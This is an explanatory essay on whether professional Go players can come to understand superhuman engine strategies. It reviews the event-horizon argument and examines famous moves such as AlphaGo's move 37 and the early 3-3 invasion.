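# Can Human Understanding Keep Pace with AI Strategies? The Evidence from Go

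## What are Go and Go programs, and what counts as understanding their play?

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Professionals in China, Japan and Korea make a living from it, and collections of expert games go back to the 1600s. Computers played it badly for decades, until programs from DeepMind, Google's AI company, beat the best players in the world in 2016 and 2017. No human has since caught up with the strongest programs in games without a handicap. This history makes Go the best available test of the event-horizon argument, the claim that once machines pass some level of ability, people can no longer come to understand their strategies. Running that test requires a definition of understanding.

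### The game

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones do not move after they are placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, or eyes, is safe because the opponent can never fill both at once. The ko rule forbids a player to recreate the previous position, which prevents endless capture and recapture of the same stone. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Under the scoring that most programs use, players get a point for every intersection they occupy or surround.

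Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives 7.5 points as the typical komi, and the half point rules out draws. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with two or more handicap stones on the board. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by the games blogger Frank Lantz in August 2026, values a two-stone handicap at about 18 points when White's komi is only half a point.

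A game has three phases. In the opening, players claim the corners and then the sides, where the edges of the board help enclose territory. Much of this play follows joseki, standard sequences of moves in one corner that players usually memorize. In the middlegame, which often lasts more than 100 moves, players invade each other's areas and attack groups that do not yet have two eyes. In the endgame, they settle the borders. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found an average game length of 216 moves, with the middle half of games between 176 and 254.

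The middlegame is the hardest part for people. Early stones barely interact, and late in the game few sensible moves remain. In Shin and colleagues' illustration, there are perhaps five late in the game, compared with thirty in the middle. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this by measuring how much the fate of each group depends on the fate of the others. This dependence builds through the opening, peaks in the middlegame and falls as groups settle.

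### How an engine picks a move

An engine is a program that plays or analyses a board game, and a superhuman engine is one that beats every human in even games. Michael Nielsen's *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* recounts that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scored positions using more than 8,000 factors, most of which expressed existing chess knowledge as numbers. Nobody managed to write such a list for Go, where strong players talk of "good shape" and rely heavily on intuition. DeepMind instead used a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers that training tunes little by little.

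Most strong engines now follow the design of AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (October 2017). The original AlphaGo had three networks, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs, though people still speak of a policy network and a value network. The policy output gives each possible move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The value output estimates the current player's chance of winning, which engines display as a win rate from 0 to 100 percent.

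The engine then looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position and follows one line of play at a time, at each step taking the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of tries across all moves, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c$ is 1.1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has $P = 0.5$, 80 tries and an average of 0.52, which gives 0.59. Move B has $P = 0.05$, only 4 tries and an average of 0.50, which gives 0.61, so the search tries B next. The search can therefore explore a move that the policy rates as unlikely, but it keeps trying that move only if the results stay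 good. When a line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations per move during training, in about 0.4 seconds. At full strength it plays the move with the most tries.

The engine improves its network by playing thousands of games against itself. Training then adjusts the policy toward the moves the search settled on, and the value toward the actual results. A better network makes the next search stronger, which supplies better examples for the next round. Silver and colleagues started from random play, and after three days and 4.9 million games the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the great champions of the era, by 100 games to 0. During training it found several joseki that professionals already used, and later preferred variations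 that nobody had known. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, simple chains of capture threats that human beginners learn almost at once.

A user gets candidate moves, win rates and expected continuations, but no step in this procedure produces a reason for a move. A person has to work out any explanation. Nielsen wrote in 2016 that the network "gets good for reasons no one really understands", because its skill comes from billions of small automatic adjustments.

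### Elo ratings

Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their games, which is half when the ratings are equal, about three quarters at a gap of 200 points and about 91 percent at 400. The formula can also be used to estimate a rating gap from results. When KataGo, the engine that Wu built, won 254 of 400 games against a rival program, Wu converted the result into a lead of 96 points, give or take 37. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable.

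In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran among their own programs, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol rated 3,739, its successor Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Based on the last gap, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win 87 percent of games against Master, and in a separate match it won 89 of 100. AlphaGo Zero rated only 3,055 when it picked moves from its policy alone, without search. Very large gaps are hard to measure with ratings because the weaker side wins so rarely, about one game in 300 at a gap of 1,000 points. Handicap stones are a more practical measure of such gaps.

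### When people could study the programs

| Program | Public from | What outsiders could study |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | March 2016 (match with Lee Sedol) | The moves of its games |
| Master, a later AlphaGo | January 2017 (online games) | The moves; from December 2017, win rates for common openings |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | A description of the method, and game records |
| Leela Zero | October 2017 | The program itself, with win rates and expected continuations |
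| KataGo | 2019 | The program itself, with win rates, score leads and a map of expected territory |

DeepMind never released AlphaGo for others to run. In May 2017 it began publishing 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself (Hassabis and Silver, 2017, *AlphaGo's next move*), but players had to work out the reasons for the moves themselves. The main exception was AlphaGo Teach, an online tool released that December, which gave win rates for moves in 6,000 popular opening sequences (SiliconANGLE, 2017, *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo*). It covered only the opening, and players could not enter their own positions.

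Leela Zero removed that limit. It is an open-source remake of AlphaGo Zero, and with a companion program such as Lizzie, a player can watch its search on any position. Shin and colleagues therefore treat October 2017 as the date when professionals could first see an engine's evaluations as well as its moves. That date is probably too early for access to a strong engine. The first releases contained code but no trained network as strong as AlphaGo Zero's. Leela Zero's documentation estimates that recreating one would take about 1,700 years on an ordinary computer, which is why volunteers pooled their machines. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that Facebook's program of that name was the first open-source program to show clearly superhuman play, winning all 20 of its games against top professionals. Facebook opened it to the public in 2018. A delay between AlphaGo's victories and any change in human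 play could therefore reflect the wait for usable tools as much as any difficulty in the ideas.

KataGo added the score lead, an estimate of how many points a player is ahead. Suppose a student leads by 30 points and plays a move that loses 10. The win rate might slip only from 99.5 to 99 percent, while the score lead drops from 30 to 20. KataGo's documentation likewise says that estimates of territory and score help with amateur games, where many instructive errors would never change the result between professionals. In a close endgame, a one-point mistake can sharply lower the win rate, though the score lead falls by only one point.

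People also count points during a game, and Morse told Lantz that this made KataGo "immediately more useful as an educational tool" than earlier engines. That is an experienced teacher's opinion, not a measured effect, but KataGo's training gives it some support. Wu had the network predict the final score and the owner of every intersection because a win or loss alone does not show which part of the board went wrong. Training without those predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. A human student who sees only a win rate has much the same problem. However, neither a win rate nor a score estimate shows how hard a position is for a person to play, since both assume engine-level moves from there on.

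### Five levels of understanding

People who disagree about whether professionals "understand" engine play often have different achievements in mind. It helps to separate five.

The least demanding kind of understanding is seeing that a strategy works, which a player can do without being able to play that way. When DeepMind showed some of AlphaGo's self-play games to leading professionals in 2017, the world champion Gu Li called them "incredible" and said there was much to learn from them.

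The next step is copying a program's moves. Ke Jie, then the world number one, opened a 2017 game against AlphaGo with a stone on the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from each edge of a corner. Hassabis and Silver point out that humans rarely chose this move and that AlphaGo favoured it.

Adapting means using an idea where the model no longer fits exactly. Morse's example is a player who knows a joseki and abandons it halfway because stones elsewhere on the board have made another move more urgent.

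Explaining means giving reasons that hold up when tested. Morse described to Lantz one way to test them. A player forms a theory, uses it to predict that a certain move should gain half a point, and then checks the move with KataGo. If KataGo's evaluation is a loss of three points, the theory needs to be revised.

The most demanding level is judging unaided when a strategy is right, including when the engine is wrong. Morse reports that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player in 2026, has sometimes said in commentaries on his own games that KataGo's recommended move is wrong and another is correct. The levels are not strictly ordered, since a strong player may adapt an idea well but be unable to say why it works.

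Most of the evidence about professionals comes from game records, which list the date, the players, the result and every move in order. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses a collection with more than 118,000 usable games. Copying is easy to see in such data when players use a sequence that engines favour and that humans rarely played before a certain date. Whether players recognise that a strategy works can only be inferred from when they start to adopt it, and adoption does not reveal their motive. Beheim describes an opening move that was gaining popularity until 1996, when Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it. The move soon vanished from professional play, but we cannot tell from the records which players saw the fault themselves and which trusted his judgement.

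Game records give partial evidence of whether players can adapt. Researchers can use an engine to grade human moves, as *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) did for 5.8 million professional decisions between 1950 and 2021, and can check whether players still choose well in positions that appear in no earlier recorded game. But a good move in such a position may still be copied from something the player saw on an engine at home, and the database doesn't record home study. The records also give evidence of unaided judgement, because professionals are not allowed to consult an engine during official games, although Shin and colleagues also analysed a match in which one player did.

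Game records don't show whether players can explain their moves. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot directly observe a change in how a player evaluates positions and have to infer it from the moves. To find out whether players can give reasons, researchers have to read their commentaries, question them, or test them on positions they have never seen.

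## Why might machine strategies pass beyond human understanding?

The image of an event horizon entered discussions of AI as a claim about prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. He called that event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The phrase "event horizon" does not appear in the essay, but Vinge wrote that novelists who tried to extrapolate carefully had already met the problem and felt "an opaque wall across the future".

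Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, called Vinge's view the "event horizon" in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). In the strong version he summarised, you must be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it will do. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level. LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis* explains that nobody can see past the arrival of superintelligence, just as nobody can see past the event horizon of a black hole. It adds that the argument does not rule out every prediction. For example, a spectator in 2017 could be nearly certain that AlphaGo would win without knowing where it would play next.

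Even if the Deep Blue argument is sound, it gives little support to the claim that people cannot understand machine strategies. That claim needs separate support because a player has to find a strong move to predict it, but can start from the move itself when trying to understand it. Students do this when a teacher shows them something they would never have found.

### From prediction to understanding

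Ted Chiang (2000) imagined science passing beyond human understanding in a one-page story for the journal *Nature*. The story takes the form of an editorial published 25 years after the last human scientist submitted original research. Gene therapy has created "metahumans", who share their findings through a digital link to the brain. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers, and human scientists spend their careers interpreting metahuman papers and taking metahuman devices apart. The metahumans are altered people, not machines, and people already born cannot join them because the therapy works only before an embryo's brain begins to form. The interpreters still make some progress, and experiments have confirmed their reading of one set of decade-old publications.

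Yudkowsky (2016), writing in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* while the match with Lee Sedol was still going on, suspected that some professional commentators had misread the first two games. They had thought that the games favoured Lee and then shifted to AlphaGo. But AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored its margin of victory, so Lee might have been losing ground steadily in positions that looked even. "AlphaGo's strength isn't visible to us", Yudkowsky wrote, because professionals did not understand what its moves meant.

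He distinguished two ways people can miss a good strategy. With "cognitive uncontainability", the best option is not among those a person considers. With "strong cognitive uncontainability", a person who sees the option still cannot tell that it is good. His example is someone in the 11th century who looks at a diagram of an air conditioner. Without knowing how pressure relates to heat, that person would dismiss it as a stupid way to cool a house.

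The example is weaker support for a permanent barrier than it looks. People in the 11th century had much the same brains as people today, but lacked some physics that schools now teach to teenagers. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky also added a note saying that the result had "at least partially invalidated" his post. He wrote that machines might spend longer than he had thought in what he called the Kasparov Window, where they are partly superhuman but flawed enough for a person to understand and sometimes beat. He expected stronger programs to settle the question within a few years.

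*Chasm of comprehension*, a blog essay from the week in October 2017 when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, compares people facing the most powerful AI to an ant looking up at a human. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger (2018) asked whether AlphaGo's innovations were "beyond the capacity of the human brain" or whether people could learn them now that a new master had demonstrated them. He left that question open, but he worried more that AI would make good decisions for reasons that human language could not express, which could happen even if people learned the moves.

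*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) applies a horizon of understanding to Go. Li, a researcher at ByteDance, defines an "Intelligence Horizon" as the set of steps simple enough for a given mind to process, and cites AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee as the main evidence. Past the horizon, in what Li calls "Check-but-never-Know", people can check that a strategy wins and memorise the results, but can never know why it wins. In terms of the five levels of understanding, they could see that a strategy works and copy it, but could get no further.

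### The argument and three routes to it

These writers leave some of their steps unstated. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines find strategies much stronger than any that people have found.
2. Those strategies depend on knowledge that people lack, and not only on faster calculation.
3. Beyond some level of machine ability, people cannot acquire that knowledge.
4. Beyond that level, therefore, people can no longer come to understand machine strategies.

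AlphaGo and its successors established premise 1 for Go. Premise 2 is only partly true. AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without search, so much of its strength came from calculation. A player can understand that an engine won a fight by reading it ten moves deeper, and still lose such fights. A gap in playing strength can therefore make the gap in understanding look larger than it is.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, and people have at least three separate reasons for believing it.

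One reason is speed. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster. People could understand any of its ideas, but would never have time to absorb them all. The original AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) points out that this is more than a person could study in a lifetime. At one position a minute for ten hours a day, studying them all would take about 137 years. Mathematicians have begun to discuss a similar problem. Terence Tao lectured in July 2026 on the shift from scarce to abundant proofs, and *AI × LEARNING* (Yisu, 2026) identified the slow human work of verifying and absorbing proofs as the new shortage.

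Human memory and attention may also have a ceiling. Vinge described "strong superhumanity" as a difference in kind, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. If the gap between some machines and people is like the gap between people and dogs, extra time will not help people understand those machines' strategies.

Li tries to derive such a ceiling from physics. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can process only so many bits per second. But this limit is far too high to explain anything about Go. At body temperature, Li's formula gives a limit of about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second, while a compressed Leela Zero network takes up about 90 megabytes, or $7 \times 10^{8}$ bits. Machines also don't need more power than a brain to play well. Egri-Nagy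 and Törmänen note that a hobbyist's computer drawing under 10 watts can play at a superhuman level, although training the network takes vastly more. If people have a ceiling in Go, its cause is psychological, such as a limit on how many groups a player can keep in mind at once.

Li's argument also needs the assumption that some Go strategies are irreducible. People routinely follow long arguments that they could never grasp in one step, by breaking them into a chain of easy ones. Li accepts this and says that no such chain exists if the machine's strategy is irreducible, but does not show that any Go strategy is. The remaining reason to believe premise 3 is that some knowledge may have no short explanation.

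### How compressible is Go knowledge?

Knowledge is compressible when a shorter description can convey the same information. A table of the squares of the first million numbers has a million entries, and the rule "multiply the number by itself" replaces all of them. A record of a million coin tosses has no such rule, so knowing it means learning the whole list.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen argue that if people can never catch up with the engines, then either human cleverness has a built-in limit or Go knowledge is not compressible. They imagine a perfect player called OmegaGo, a table listing the best move for every legal position. There are about $2.08 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, and each entry needs 592 bits, so the table would take up $1.23 \times 10^{173}$ bits. The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ particles to store it in. OmegaGo would play perfectly without any planning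 or reasoning, so the only explanation it could give a student for a move would be the table entry itself.

Perfect play does, however, have a very short description. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of compressibility, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. For perfect Go that program is tiny, since it only has to try every possible continuation and choose the best, but no computer could ever finish running it. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe this as OmegaGo again, with a long computation in place of a large memory. To be useful to people, a description must be both short and usable within the time of a game.

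Engines show that Go strategy can be greatly compressed. The 90-megabyte Leela Zero network is vastly smaller than the table, and its play is superhuman, though not perfect. But it is still as large as the text of about 150 long books, and it consists of numbers instead of sentences. Nobody knows whether there is a much smaller version made of concepts a person could learn. Complexity theory doesn't settle the matter. Finding the winner of an arbitrary Go position is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But a perfect player starting from an empty board might be able to avoid the hard positions.

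Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also see a practical difficulty for students. Often a professional's moves are all good and the engine's are each slightly better, for reasons that involve the whole board, so a student who compares the two may find nothing to learn. The student could instead memorise long sequences and the whole-board positions they suit, but then a single unexpected reply can leave the student not knowing what to do next.

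Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's main reason for optimism comes from mathematics. Complex numbers, which involve the square root of minus one, were once extremely hard to grasp and are now standard textbook material. Go may advance by similar leaps. The comparison shows that a hard idea can become easy, but it does not guarantee that every hard idea will. The two researchers conclude that nobody can rule out humans reaching the engines' level until someone solves the game or finds clear evidence that engines are close to perfect play.

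Whether a strategy is beyond human understanding also depends on the level of understanding meant. Human expertise in Go could never be summarized very briefly. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe it as a large set of "mini skills" that players find hard to put into words, and professionals acquire them through years of practice. If a strategy had no short explanation, players could not explain it, but they might still learn to adapt it through practice, as they always have. The lack of reasons in an engine's output doesn't show that no explanation exists, because nobody built engines to give reasons.

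### A model of lags and ceilings

A small model shows which of these obstacles would produce a true horizon. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it uses ability as a stand-in for understanding. Let $M_t$ be the ability of the best machine in year $t$ and $H_t$ the ability of the best people. Each year, people close a fraction $r$ of the gap:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + r\,(M_t - H_t)$$

Suppose machines improve by a steady amount $v$ each year, while people close a fraction $r$ of the gap. The gap settles at $v/r$, where the amount people close each year equals the amount machines add. If machines gain 100 Elo a year and $r$ is 0.5, a gap of 1,000 Elo would fall to 600 after one year, then 400, 300 and 250, and eventually settle at 200. People would then be as strong as the machines were two years earlier.

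Now suppose that machine ability grows exponentially, at a rate $g$ per year. Elo ratings, which measure only differences, cannot describe this case, so think of ability as the number of useful ideas that a player knows. People then settle at a fixed share of machine ability:

$$\frac{H}{M} = \frac{r}{r+g}$$

If machine ability doubles every year ($g = 1$) and $r$ is still 0.5, the share is one third. Machines might know 300 ideas while people know 100, and a year later 600 while people know 200. The gap doubles from 200 ideas to 400. But people always know as much as the machines knew about 1.6 years earlier, so they eventually learn every idea, and there is no horizon even though exponential growth keeps widening the gap.

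If machines only improve faster than people do, human understanding lags behind. But if human ability can't rise above some level $C$, the gap grows for as long as machines improve, and people can never understand a strategy that demands more than $C$. This limit fits the definition in *The event horizon is near*, a short blog post that calls an event horizon "a surface beyond which one can never know anything".

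Knowledge that has no short explanation affects $r$. If stronger machines use strategies that take longer to learn, $r$ falls as the machines improve, and the lag grows. If $r$ fell fast enough, human ability would level off at a practical ceiling, even if no single idea were too hard for a person to understand. Better tools, such as the open-source engines that followed AlphaGo, raise $r$.

### Finding a strategy is harder than learning it

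The main reply to the event-horizon argument is that people don't have to discover a machine's strategy themselves to understand it, and they can have help understanding it.

Strong sequences are hard to discover because there are so many possibilities to search. Beheim counts more than 94 quadrillion possible games within the first seven moves. Once an engine has picked out a promising sequence, players can study it and the most natural replies. In Fairbairn's forum thread *On AI vs human thinking*, one participant looks at an engine's choice in a joseki and asks, "Why didn't I think of that?", then offers an explanation and admits that it is post hoc. A strong player can usually come up with some reason for a move after seeing it, and the reason may be wrong.

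Players also inherit what earlier players worked out. Beheim suggests treating Go as a problem that people have worked on for almost two thousand years in "a distributed, collective programme". He thinks AlphaGo's play was not necessarily revolutionary to professionals in 2016, but would have been in 1916, and would have looked like a totally alien game to players in feudal Japan. Shared knowledge grew over those centuries while brains stayed the same, so a strategy that baffles the best players of one generation is weak evidence of a permanent human limit.

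Collective study may even have kept human players ahead of the machine in a few joseki for a while. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that Michael Redmond, an American professional, suspected people still handled some joseki better than AlphaGo because generations of players had analysed them so intensely. This was hard to check because AlphaGo seemed to avoid those joseki when it played against itself.

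The reply is convincing about speed but less so about a ceiling, because a professional plays alone, without books or colleagues. One study group might master an engine's treatment of the corners and another its endgame, and the community would then understand more than any player could use in a game. This is less of a problem for researchers who can keep notes and consult each other. Learning by example can also spread moves faster than the reasons for them. In 2020, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen saw a growing tendency to mimic AI moves "without properly understanding them", and thought it was probably a new kind of dogma.

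### What each obstacle predicts for Go records

The three obstacles would leave different traces in professional games. To tell them apart, researchers have to grade every year's moves with the same version of an engine. Otherwise improvements in the engine could hide improvements in the players.

| Obstacle | What game records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Players keep gaining on a fixed engine, while the gap to the newest one settles or grows | Gains stop well short of the fixed engine, despite years of access to it |
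| A ceiling | Gains level off below the fixed engine, even among players who grew up with engines, and errors persist in complicated middlegames | Steady gains in the middlegame, with no sign of slowing |
| No short explanation | Gains are concentrated in openings and joseki that players can memorise, and fade when a game leaves known sequences | Similar gains in positions that nobody has recorded before |

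Two of these patterns could easily appear together. A player who relies on memorised sequences will also struggle in complicated middlegames, so mistakes in them could be explained by either a ceiling or a lack of explanations.

Slow learning can also look like a ceiling. Suppose players in the model start 1,000 points behind an engine that never changes and close a tenth of the remaining gap each year. They gain 100 points in the first year, but after ten years they are still about 350 points behind and gaining only about 35 a year. On a graph of noisy game results, this slowdown would be hard to distinguish from a ceiling. Professionals have had strong engines of their own for less than ten years.

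## Which moves by Go programs baffled professionals, and were they explained?

Single moves give quicker but rougher evidence than years of game records, because commentators recorded what they thought both on the day and later.

### The matches of 2016 and 2017

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* called Lee the best player of the last decade and noted that many people had expected such a result to take another ten years. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (Sun, 2017) reports that a newer version played 60 online games under the name Master in January 2017, several against the world's top players, and won them all. In May it beat Ke Jie by three games to none in Wuzhen, China. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, followed in October.

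According to Sun, the version that played Ke could give the 2016 version three handicap stones and still have a roughly even game. After his first loss, Ke said the 2016 program had been "still close to human" and the new one was "a god of Go".

### Move 37

Go players traditionally use the third line to secure territory and the fourth to build influence, the effect of strong stones on the area around them. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally from an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it toward the edge. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, so the shoulder hit lands on the fourth.

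In the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line as a shoulder hit against a white stone on the fourth. White could push along the fourth line and take more territory than usual, while Black gained strength in the centre. By the standards of the time, this was a bad trade for Black. Sun puts the chance that a human would choose the move at 1 in 10,000, though Sun's article places the move in the wrong game. The estimate came from a network DeepMind had trained to predict human moves.

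In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that players suspected the human operator of placing the stone on the wrong point. According to a viewer in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, Michael Redmond, commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. At DeepMind's London office, the staff member narrating the match was taken aback, and the people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's estimates had favoured it from the middle of the game, while professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead.

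A partial explanation appeared the same day. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, Anders Kierulf (2016), who had watched two professionals' commentaries, connected the move to AlphaGo's earlier play on that side of the board. In his account, Black's move 15 was a probing move that players usually save for much later. Black added a stone at move 29, and the shoulder hit then made the whole formation work. Black ended up with about ten points of territory there. This explains the move's purpose but doesn't show that the alternatives were worse.

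Later engine analysis suggests that move 37 was good but less decisive than its reputation implies. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. KataGo's main developer wrote in the discussion of move 37 that the engine's evaluation barely changes across that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Silver's recollection that the move "ended up winning the game" therefore seems too strong.

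The developer also reported that a recent KataGo network, before any search, gives the move a probability of about 25 percent. KataGo's network learned from its own games, while the network that gave the move a 1-in-10,000 probability was trained to imitate people. The lower figure measures how far the move was from human habit, and is weak evidence of how hard the move is to understand.

It may still be hard to explain. There are no critical tactics, and a strong player can easily see the shapes that each continuation produces, but it is hard to judge whether those shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. The developer doubted that anyone could put that judgment into words in a way that is "real" and not "merely curiosity-stopping", and thought that professionals who now judge such moves differently had probably learned this mostly from practice and feedback.

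Lee came to see the move as evidence of creativity, according to remarks that Google DeepMind quotes. By 2020, Silver was describing it as part of Go knowledge and a move that people considered reasonable to play. Silver is not a neutral witness, but if he is right, professionals took at most four years to go from disbelief to recognising that such a move can work, and some could probably adapt it. Nobody seems to have explained when a fifth-line shoulder hit is better than the alternatives.

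### The early 3-3 invasion

The clearest success for human understanding involves a move that teachers used to forbid. Many players open by placing a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, or star point, which leaves room for the opponent to invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and take the corner. If Black invades, White blocks on one side, Black crawls out along the third line, and White builds a wall above Black's stones. In the textbook sequence, Black then secures the corner with two moves on the second line, and White's answers repair the weak points in the wall.

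A 3-3 invasion lets the opponent build a wall, which may be of little use late in the game but is worth more in the opening, when the board beyond it is nearly empty. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo*, from spring 2017, explains that players had long rejected the early invasion because it gave away too much influence. Xu Ying, a professional who commented on Ke's first game, told Sun's readers that teachers would never let a child play the 3-3 point so early. Yang Rong, who had captained Ke's team, remembered being scolded for trying moves like AlphaGo's.

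AlphaGo left out the final exchanges on the second line. This made Black's corner slightly less secure, but Black could still protect it by escaping along the side or by finishing the textbook sequence later. If White prevented one, Black could do the other. Leaving out the exchanges also meant that White didn't get to play the replies that would have completed its wall, so Black took territory and gave up only moderate influence.

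This explanation is in Go terms, and a student can check it by playing out both versions. Teachers may have been right that the full textbook sequence was bad in the opening, but they were wrong to treat its last moves as a necessary part of invading.

Professionals copied the idea within months. Master played it regularly in January 2017, and DeepMind reported before the Wuzhen match that at least one professional had tried it in an official game. So Sun's statement that AlphaGo was the only player known to risk the move that early was already out of date when Ke played it against AlphaGo at move 7 on 23 May. Ke said he copied the move deliberately to see how the program would handle its own strategy. A few days later, players frequently used AlphaGo's moves at the LG Cup, an international tournament.

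In October 2017, Nextgov reported that professionals were experimenting with the invasion without clearly winning more often, perhaps because they didn't know how to follow it up. Gains in the opening may also be too small to show up in results. KataGo's developer points out that the errors in the rest of a human game are large enough to outweigh them.

By 2020, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen had seen strong programs go further and invade at 3-3 as early as the second move. Although a good explanation existed in 2017, some ordinary players who use the new 3-3 sequence still take it on trust. In the discussion of move 37, one average amateur gave a 3-3 invasion sequence as an example of what AlphaGo had changed, and said that older variations had disappeared "because we have been told they are now bad".

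### An attachment that professionals could not settle

Shortly before the match with Lee, AlphaGo played three games against itself. DeepMind published them in September 2016 with commentary by Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015. Two world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, helped him write it. The American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016) called the result "exhaustive analysis". The strangest move they had to explain was White's 20th in the third game. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that it is not a misprint.

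Black had a lone stone on a 3-4 point in one corner. White would normally approach such a stone from a short distance, but AlphaGo attached, placing a stone directly against it. The three professionals examined Black's natural replies. If Black defended the corner, White built strength toward the left and then extended along that side.

To judge the result, they used tewari, a technique of reaching the same position by a different order of moves. If the new order includes a move that a player would never have chosen, that player's stones are inefficiently placed. Here it included two black moves in clearly the wrong direction, so the result favoured White. If Black instead blocked from the outside, White lived in the corner, and Black's wall faced an open left side where it was hard to use.

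This explained why two obvious answers to the move fail. But the group found many complicated variations and had "not reached a definite conclusion" about whether the move was good. Fan repeated at the end of the commentary that they could not say for sure. Two world champions had months to study the game and access to AlphaGo's win rates, but they could explain only part of the move.

The three professionals made more progress later in the same game. White's move 136 seemed to give away points for nothing. AlphaGo's data included a predicted continuation 69 moves long, which helped the group understand why Black had avoided one line. After several hours, they believed that move 136 stopped Black from capturing in a more profitable way. Zhou then found a forcing move for Black that left three white stones with no escape, which seemed to ruin the explanation. The group looked again and found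 that White still came out ahead even if the three stones died, which gave them a better explanation than their first.

The professionals also criticised AlphaGo's play. Fan wrote that White's move 126 lost territory and "must be called a mistake". But Gu and Zhou had earlier called the game "totally one-sided" in White's favour when AlphaGo gave White only a 51.5 percent chance of winning. Fan blamed this on relying too much on a feeling about the position.

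### Move 78

In the fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo misjudged one of his moves. Lee had White and was behind. At move 78 he played a wedge, a stone between two enemy stones, in the middle of the board. Redmond, quoted by The Korea Times (2017), called it brilliant and said it surprised him. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that Lee would play there at below 1 in 10,000, according to a forum participant's recollection of an interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive (*Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*).

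AlphaGo's next move was a mistake. Hassabis wrote during the game that the program's evaluation had reflected the problem only at around move 87. The low probability partly explains the mistake, because AlphaGo had probably searched the wedge very little before it appeared. But it spent its usual minute or so on the reply and still chose badly. The trouble was probably too many moves away for a little extra time to have helped, as one participant in the thread argued.

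The wedge was not the winning move it first appeared to be. Players reported that Gu Li had called it divine, but according to the start of the same thread (2016), written on the day of the game, two professional commentators couldn't make it work against correct play. Black's better answer was the point directly below the wedge. It was hard to find, and another professional, An Younggil, admitted he missed it while watching.

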